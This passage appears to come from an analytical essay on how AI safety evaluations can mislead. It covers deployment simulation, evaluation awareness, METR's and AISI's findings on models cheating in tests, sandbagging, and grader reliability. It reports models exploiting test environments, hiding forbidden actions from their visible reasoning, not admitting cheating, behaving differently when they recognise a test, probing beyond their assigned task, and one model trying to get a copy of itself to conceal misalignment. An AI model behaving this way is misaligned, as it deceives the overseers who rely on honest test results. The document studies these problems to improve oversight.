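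The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this difference. This is encouraging, because a developer has much more control over its own software than over its users.

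R/F does not completely isolate a change in users. GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies in the old conversations, and GPT-5.4 wrote those in the new ones. A model might behave differently when it continues a conversation that another model began.

A developer cannot calculate R before release, but it can measure the environment's error on the current model. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.2 for GPT-5.5 in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). To forecast the effect of releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared simulations of Sol and GPT-5.5, so that faults common to both simulations would largely cancel. It expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health replies. It counted changes as significant at the 0.1 level without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about one comparison in ten would appear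 significant by chance if nothing had changed.

For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the variation during deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest making forecasts from only the most recent conversations, which they had not done for their own.

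### Whether models recognise the simulation

To see whether the simulation reduces evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's output from real conversations, simulated ones and conventional tests. They had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether each item came from a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of the conventional tests.

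They also searched the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of conventional alignment tests. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the same two groups. In simulation, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real conversations.

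The near-perfect detection of conventional tests came largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A model that recognises a mathematics exam has little reason to answer differently, so the high detection rate does not show that all those scores are distorted. The comparison also favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations, which might help it recognise the simulation. OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that this is not a serious problem, since metagaming was again very rare in the simulation.

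### Filtered traffic and a shared grader

The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, API use and conversations with attached files. Someone planning a crime may well prefer a temporary chat, so the rates for deliberate misuse could be too low. The forecasts and outcomes came from similarly filtered traffic, so comparing them cannot show whether the rates are too low.

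Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's errors. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 contain a particular kind of misbehaviour, both before and after release. If the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 20 per 100,000 both times. The forecast will match the rate measured in deployment, but both will be twice the true rate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

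Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study with the same data. OpenAI itself could not fairly compare its forecast for GPT-5.5 with the outcome, because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing the forecast. It promised to make comparing forecasts with outcomes a priority.

### Rare and new failures

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The company therefore describes the simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

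Sampling risky conversations more heavily would help measure rare failures. Suppose all the failures of one kind occur in a recognisable 1% of conversations, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 within that group. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million, but a million conversations from the risky group would contain about ten failures. Dividing the rate measured in that group by 100 would give the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach for future work, though it requires knowing where the failures are likely to occur.

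The team searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. If the search can detect anything that appears at least ten times, a new kind is unlikely to be more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is thin. The search would have found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, in a simulation before release, but that is only one behaviour, and it was fairly common and already known to the researchers.

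Some failures appear only in use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find them after release by having models analyse how users respond. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks revealed failures that its existing pre-release tests had missed, and that it paused access to the model. Deployment simulation is likely to work poorly in such cases because it relies on conversations with earlier models, which contain few examples of the new kind of task.

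### Simulating agents and their tools

An agent's next step depends on files and online services that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent.

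To check how realistic the simulator was, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. With the simplest version of the simulator, the judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The judge now chose the simulated continuation 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. However, the researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against versions of this judge, so a different judge might be better at identifying the real continuation.

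Realistic tool responses are useful only if they lead to accurate misbehaviour rates. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work, its misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones. The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues do not report whether it did.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which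 of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. Six kinds of misbehaviour tied to agent-like work, such as false claims about tools, had forecast errors about 37 times larger than the rest. This is unsurprising because WildChat consists mostly of short chats from before such work was common.

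Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader recognise deliberate dishonesty. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour in 15 models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial high-stakes scenarios, the rankings from the two methods were almost identical (ρ = 0.97).

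Agreement this close is surprising, given how often safety benchmarks disagree. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may partly reflect ordinary faults, such as giving in to users too easily, that also appear in everyday chats. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that WildChat can be used to detect the dangers Petri was built to find. Both sets of scores also showed similar trends over time, so the models' ages may explain some of the agreement. The grader, an OpenAI model, might also favour other OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's o3 instead hardly changed the ranking, but both graders could share a bias.

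### Following agents from early habits to later failures

Deployment simulation grades one continuation at a time, so it cannot show whether an agent's early behaviour predicts later trouble. Jiang and Colditz (2026) used a cohort study to examine this in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* In medicine, a cohort study follows a defined group of people, records habits such as smoking as they arise, and observes who later becomes ill.

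Jiang and Colditz's first cohort consisted of 200 agents built on nine models from five developers. Each agent did the same 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated computer environment and kept a notebook from one task to the next. The instructions listed the files each task required but neither encouraged nor forbade opening the others in the task folder. They called opening an unneeded file "curiosity" and used "probing" for actions beyond the assignment, such as searching outside the folder or trying something the environment blocked.

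Agents showed curiosity in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probed in 18%. Agents that had shown curiosity earlier in a task had 1.96 times the odds of probing compared with agents that had not (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjusting for differences between models and tasks and for how far into the task the agent was. For example, if 15% of agents that had shown no curiosity went on to probe, about 26% of similar agents that had shown it would. Curiosity would then be a weak warning sign, since about three-quarters of the agents that showed it would not probe.

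Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent about 25% of the probing (interval 5% to 38%), provided that curiosity causes it. But an agent could open a spare file and then leave the folder because it already planned to look around, and then hiding the spare files would not help. Researchers could settle this by experiment more easily than they could for smoking, by giving half of the agents folders without spare files and comparing how often each half probed.

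The scoring seems reliable. Fixed rules were used to classify every command, and a language model's review of each task closely matched the results (κ of 0.97 for curiosity and 0.95 for probing). A human reviewer agreed with the rule-based results on all 50 randomly sampled tasks.

The second cohort, of 106 agents, did 20 tasks each. Agents that had more often examined the data before choosing a method were less likely to get the next task wrong. Each standard deviation increase in this habit was associated with 18% lower odds of a wrong or missing answer (odds ratio 0.82, interval 0.67 to 0.98). If the habit caused this difference, getting every agent to examine the data first as often as the top quarter did would prevent only about 7% of wrong or missing answers.

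Both cohorts worked in an artificial environment, so Jiang and Colditz do not claim to show how deployed agents behave. The number of agents also makes each sample look more varied than it was, because all the agents in each cohort came from the same nine models, whereas each nurse in a medical cohort has her own genes and history. The intervals treat agents as independent, so they may be too narrow for conclusions about other models. Still, agents built on the same model did not always perform alike. When two of them did the same task in the second cohort, exactly one got it right in 19% of pairs.

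## When the behavioural measurement is the weaker guide

In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, but the result depended on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR dropped the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR (2026) considers none of these a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

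The figures are *50% time horizons*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using an approach that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

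### Three answers from the same runs

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% without the cheating runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon magnifies such differences because it comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, roughly

log-odds of success = s × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

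Here t is the task length, h is the horizon, and s is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. Raising the success rate from 30% to 70% adds 1.69 to the log-odds. If s is 0.6 and the same shift occurs at every length, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1.69/0.6), or about 7.

Each way of scoring the cheating has a flaw. Counting it as failure, METR's standard method, assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) may be too low. That estimate would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it did not show, and the resulting estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.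 Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval for that estimate runs from 13 to 11,400 hours (about five and a half years of full-time work).

METR still had to judge how capable the model was, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. In this case, proxy scores were a better guide than the measurement designed to replace them. But those scores may also be unreliable, since a model that cheats on METR's tasks may cheat on other benchmarks too.

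### Cheating in cyber tests

AISI published a wider study in July. In its cyber tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

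| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and suggests that training methods matter more. Five models are too few to rule out a link, because only a perfect match between the two rankings would be statistically significant. The order of the models in the table is also uncertain. If the runs were independent, GPT-5.4's true rate could be from about 11% to 17%, a range that includes the rates for both other OpenAI models.

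The rates are lower bounds because a language model searched the records for cheating and probably missed some. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half of the time. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

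Undetected cheating raises a model's capability score and makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so a risk label based on that score errs on the side of caution. In a test of good behaviour, a model that passes by taking a shortcut looks safer than it is. Evaluators can stop cheating from inflating the capability score by marking every cheating run as a failure, but the score may then be too low. METR's figure of 11.3 hours may be too low for this reason.

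The size of the error depends on which tasks the model cheats on. If GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated successfully in 12.6% of runs, its overall success rate would have risen by at most 12.6 percentage points. METR's time-horizon estimate changed much more because it depends heavily on a few long tasks.

### Recognising a test and changing behaviour

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a score even if the model never cheats. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says the company found that its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also thinks that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. METR observed substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol.

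Evidence that a model recognises tests, such as GPT-5.2's results in the deployment simulation study, is not yet evidence that its scores are wrong. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, m₁ its misbehaviour rate in those runs and m₀ its rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₀

If a model recognises 90% of runs as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 10% of the others, the measured rate is 1.9%. In ordinary use, where the model sees no test, the rate would be about 10%. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it recognised a test, recognition would make no difference to the measured rate, however common it was. If it recognised every run as a test, the results would contain no information about how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise one.

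Researchers can estimate how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by removing the telltale clues from a random half of the runs. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is unreliable, because a crude scenario may be both easier to recognise and more tempting. Suppose removing the clues lowers recognition from 90% to 40% and raises the measured rate of misbehaviour from 1.9% to 6.4%. Solving the two resulting equations gives a rate of 1% when the model recognises the test and 10% when it doesn't. This works only if researchers can measure recognition accurately, and Anthropic says its methods for this are imperfect.

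The evidence that models recognise tests is currently much stronger than the evidence on how much this changes their scores. Recognising a test also does not necessarily make a model more cautious, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about the evaluation they were trying to solve.

### Underperforming on purpose

To underperform deliberately, or *sandbag*, a model must recognise that it is being tested, have a reason to do badly and be able to do so convincingly. According to Anthropic's risk report, models could sandbag because a person tells them to or on their own initiative, for example to improve their chances of release or reduce monitoring.

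To look for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this relies on the tested model revealing its intentions in its visible reasoning. If a review of that size found no cases, we could conclude that recognisable sandbagging occurred in less than about 0.3% of runs, but we would learn nothing about sandbagging that leaves no trace in the transcript.

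In another test, Opus 4.6 had to complete a harmful side task alongside its main one. It had become better at not mentioning the side task in its reasoning, but it scored worse than before in two other conditions. Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation for the lower scores, because the model scored high elsewhere. Still, thezvi notes that Anthropic did not explain why it was confident that the lower scores were real.

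High and low capability scores need different checks. A high score shows that the model can do the task, unless it cheated. Before concluding from a low score that the model can't do the task, testers need to know that it tried and that their methods drew out its full ability. Most reassuring capability results are low scores, so sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is a more serious problem than cheating for someone who wants to relax a strict label.

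### A grader that agrees with people on one behaviour only

Even when the record of what a model did is accurate, the measured rate can be wrong if the grader misjudges that record. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for 11 kinds of misbehaviour and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to grade four of those kinds. To check the grader, three people labelled 200 runs, and the majority label was used for each run.

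| Misbehaviour | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Not reading the required files, or reading others | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Failing to do the task as instructed | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Needless changes to the software environment | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Wasting computing resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Do and colleagues attribute the values near zero mainly to the κ paradox, because few runs contained the last two kinds of misbehaviour. They also found that disagreements clustered in runs with very long logs, which the grader may have failed to follow.

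Even allowing for the paradox, the grader may have been unsound. For changes to the environment, 92.5% agreement leaves 15 disagreements in 200 runs, and κ can then round to −0.01 only if one side flagged 14 runs and the other flagged one different run. The published results don't identify the side that flagged 14, but it was probably the grader. Fourteen out of 200 is 7%, and in the full benchmark the grader flagged this behaviour in an average of 7.6% of runs across 30 combinations of agent, model and task type. If so, people confirmed none of the 14 runs it flagged.

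One of the study's main findings, that an agent needlessly changed its environment in up to 53% of runs, depends on this grader. The agents may well have done so, but the check on the grader does not support the figure. For wasted resources, some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which told people, but not the grader, to label doubtful cases harmless.

Raw agreement can be just as misleading for a common behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each agreed with people on file reading in 85% of runs, but their κ values were only 0.08 and −0.01. Gemini's results imply that one of the two verdicts made up about 86% of the labels, so a grader that always gave that verdict would have agreed with people about as often.

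Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's α of 0.70 for safety and risk scores, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released. Gemini's κ for file reading would pass both thresholds, but its other three κ values would fail. Because of the κ paradox, a fixed minimum could reject a fairly accurate grader of rare behaviour, so developers should also report how many confirmed cases the grader caught.

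### Anthropic's advice

In November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations on how to design, run and report safety tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. The table draws on Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Its last column shows what could still go wrong if a developer followed the advice.

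| Fault | Advice | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The score rewards the wrong behaviour | Define the behaviour before testing, and count needless refusals as well as harmful answers | Experts may disagree about the right response |
| Harm develops over several messages | Have a model play the user and react to each reply | Simulated users may not behave like real ones |
| The grader makes mistakes | Compare its verdicts with those of human experts | A random sample may contain almost no cases of a rare behaviour |
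| The model knows the questions or finds a shortcut | Use new and varied test items | A model may find a shortcut that nobody foresaw |
| A difference is only noise | Report statistical uncertainty and the test configuration | Repeating a biased test gives a precise wrong answer |

Anthropic's example of the first fault is a model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm. It would score well on refusal rate, yet it would leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Anthropic would also count a simulated conversation as a failure if any of the model's replies were inappropriate. This rule is sensible, but longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so failure rates are comparable only between conversations of similar length.

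Some of the advice concerns known biases in graders, which may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. In separate criteria for good evaluations, Anthropic suggests grading with a different model from the one under test and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also recommends that tests use the same kind of access as the product. For example, a developer should not test a model through its API and then make claims about a consumer chatbot.

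Restrictions that protect outsiders during a test can also make the test less like ordinary work and perhaps easier for the model to recognise. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, and it added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed that access.

If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, checking graders and reporting uncertainty would not reveal the problem. The grader would correctly record good behaviour, and more runs would only narrow the interval around a misleading rate. To make its tests harder to recognise, Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and added realistic infrastructure. According to its risk report, Anthropic also intends to keep up parallel lines of argument about safety, so that its case does not depend on behavioural tests alone.

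Those arguments are not fully independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may also understand its monitoring better than researchers think. If they do, the same ability could weaken both the tests and the monitoring meant to catch what the tests miss.

### When a cautious label deserves more weight

How much a reassuring result should change our minds depends on how often a dangerous model would produce the same result:

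odds of danger afterwards = odds before × P(clean result | dangerous) / P(clean result | safe)

Suppose a model has a 10% probability of being dangerous, and a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 0.6%. If a dangerous model usually recognises the test and passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to 8.6%.

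In the earlier example, a safeguard is worth having whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. By that standard, the first pass would justify removing the safeguard but the second would not, though the developer would see the same score in both cases.

A cautious label deserves more weight when a dangerous model could easily have passed the behavioural test. Such a model is more likely to pass if it recognises that it is being tested, if nobody has checked the grader on that particular behaviour, or if the test differs from real use in a way that affects the danger. The label deserves even more weight if the harm would be irreversible, because the developer could not correct a mistaken release afterwards.

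The label also needs evidence of its own. The flaws in METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol would not by themselves justify a stricter label, because an unreliable test is not evidence of danger. If the main flaw is that cheating inflates a capability score, correcting for it may support a lower label.

### Labels that become impossible to refute

A developer could object that no evidence could ever count against a cautious label under this reasoning, because misbehaviour in tests is taken to show that a model is dangerous and good behaviour that it is hiding something. METR comes close to this in its report when it says it could become *more* concerned about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

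Someone who would become more worried about an AI system after either a clean or a bad test result is being inconsistent. The probability of danger before a test must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If the probability is 5% now and the two results are equally likely, a clean result can raise it to 7% only if a bad result would lower it to 3%.

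METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring about hidden dangers, because OpenAI had detected and disclosed it. METR reasoned that the same safety practices would probably have exposed more worrying tendencies too. It also gave specific reasons to doubt a cleaner result in future, including incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

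The objection still applies to a label if nobody has said what would lower it. A developer or regulator can deal with this by stating in advance which findings would lower the label. For example, testers might find that misbehaviour stays rare when they remove the clues that reveal a test, or that the monitoring catches most of the misbehaviour they plant. A cautious label kept after both findings would need a new justification.

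METR says that conventional pre-release tests cannot show whether a model has merely become better at avoiding detection, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This access could provide evidence for lowering a model's risk label as well as for raising it.

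Outside readers would still depend on what METR is free to publish. For the GPT-5.6 Sol report, OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that relied on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access will have more evidence that is non-public, so the terms of publication will matter more.
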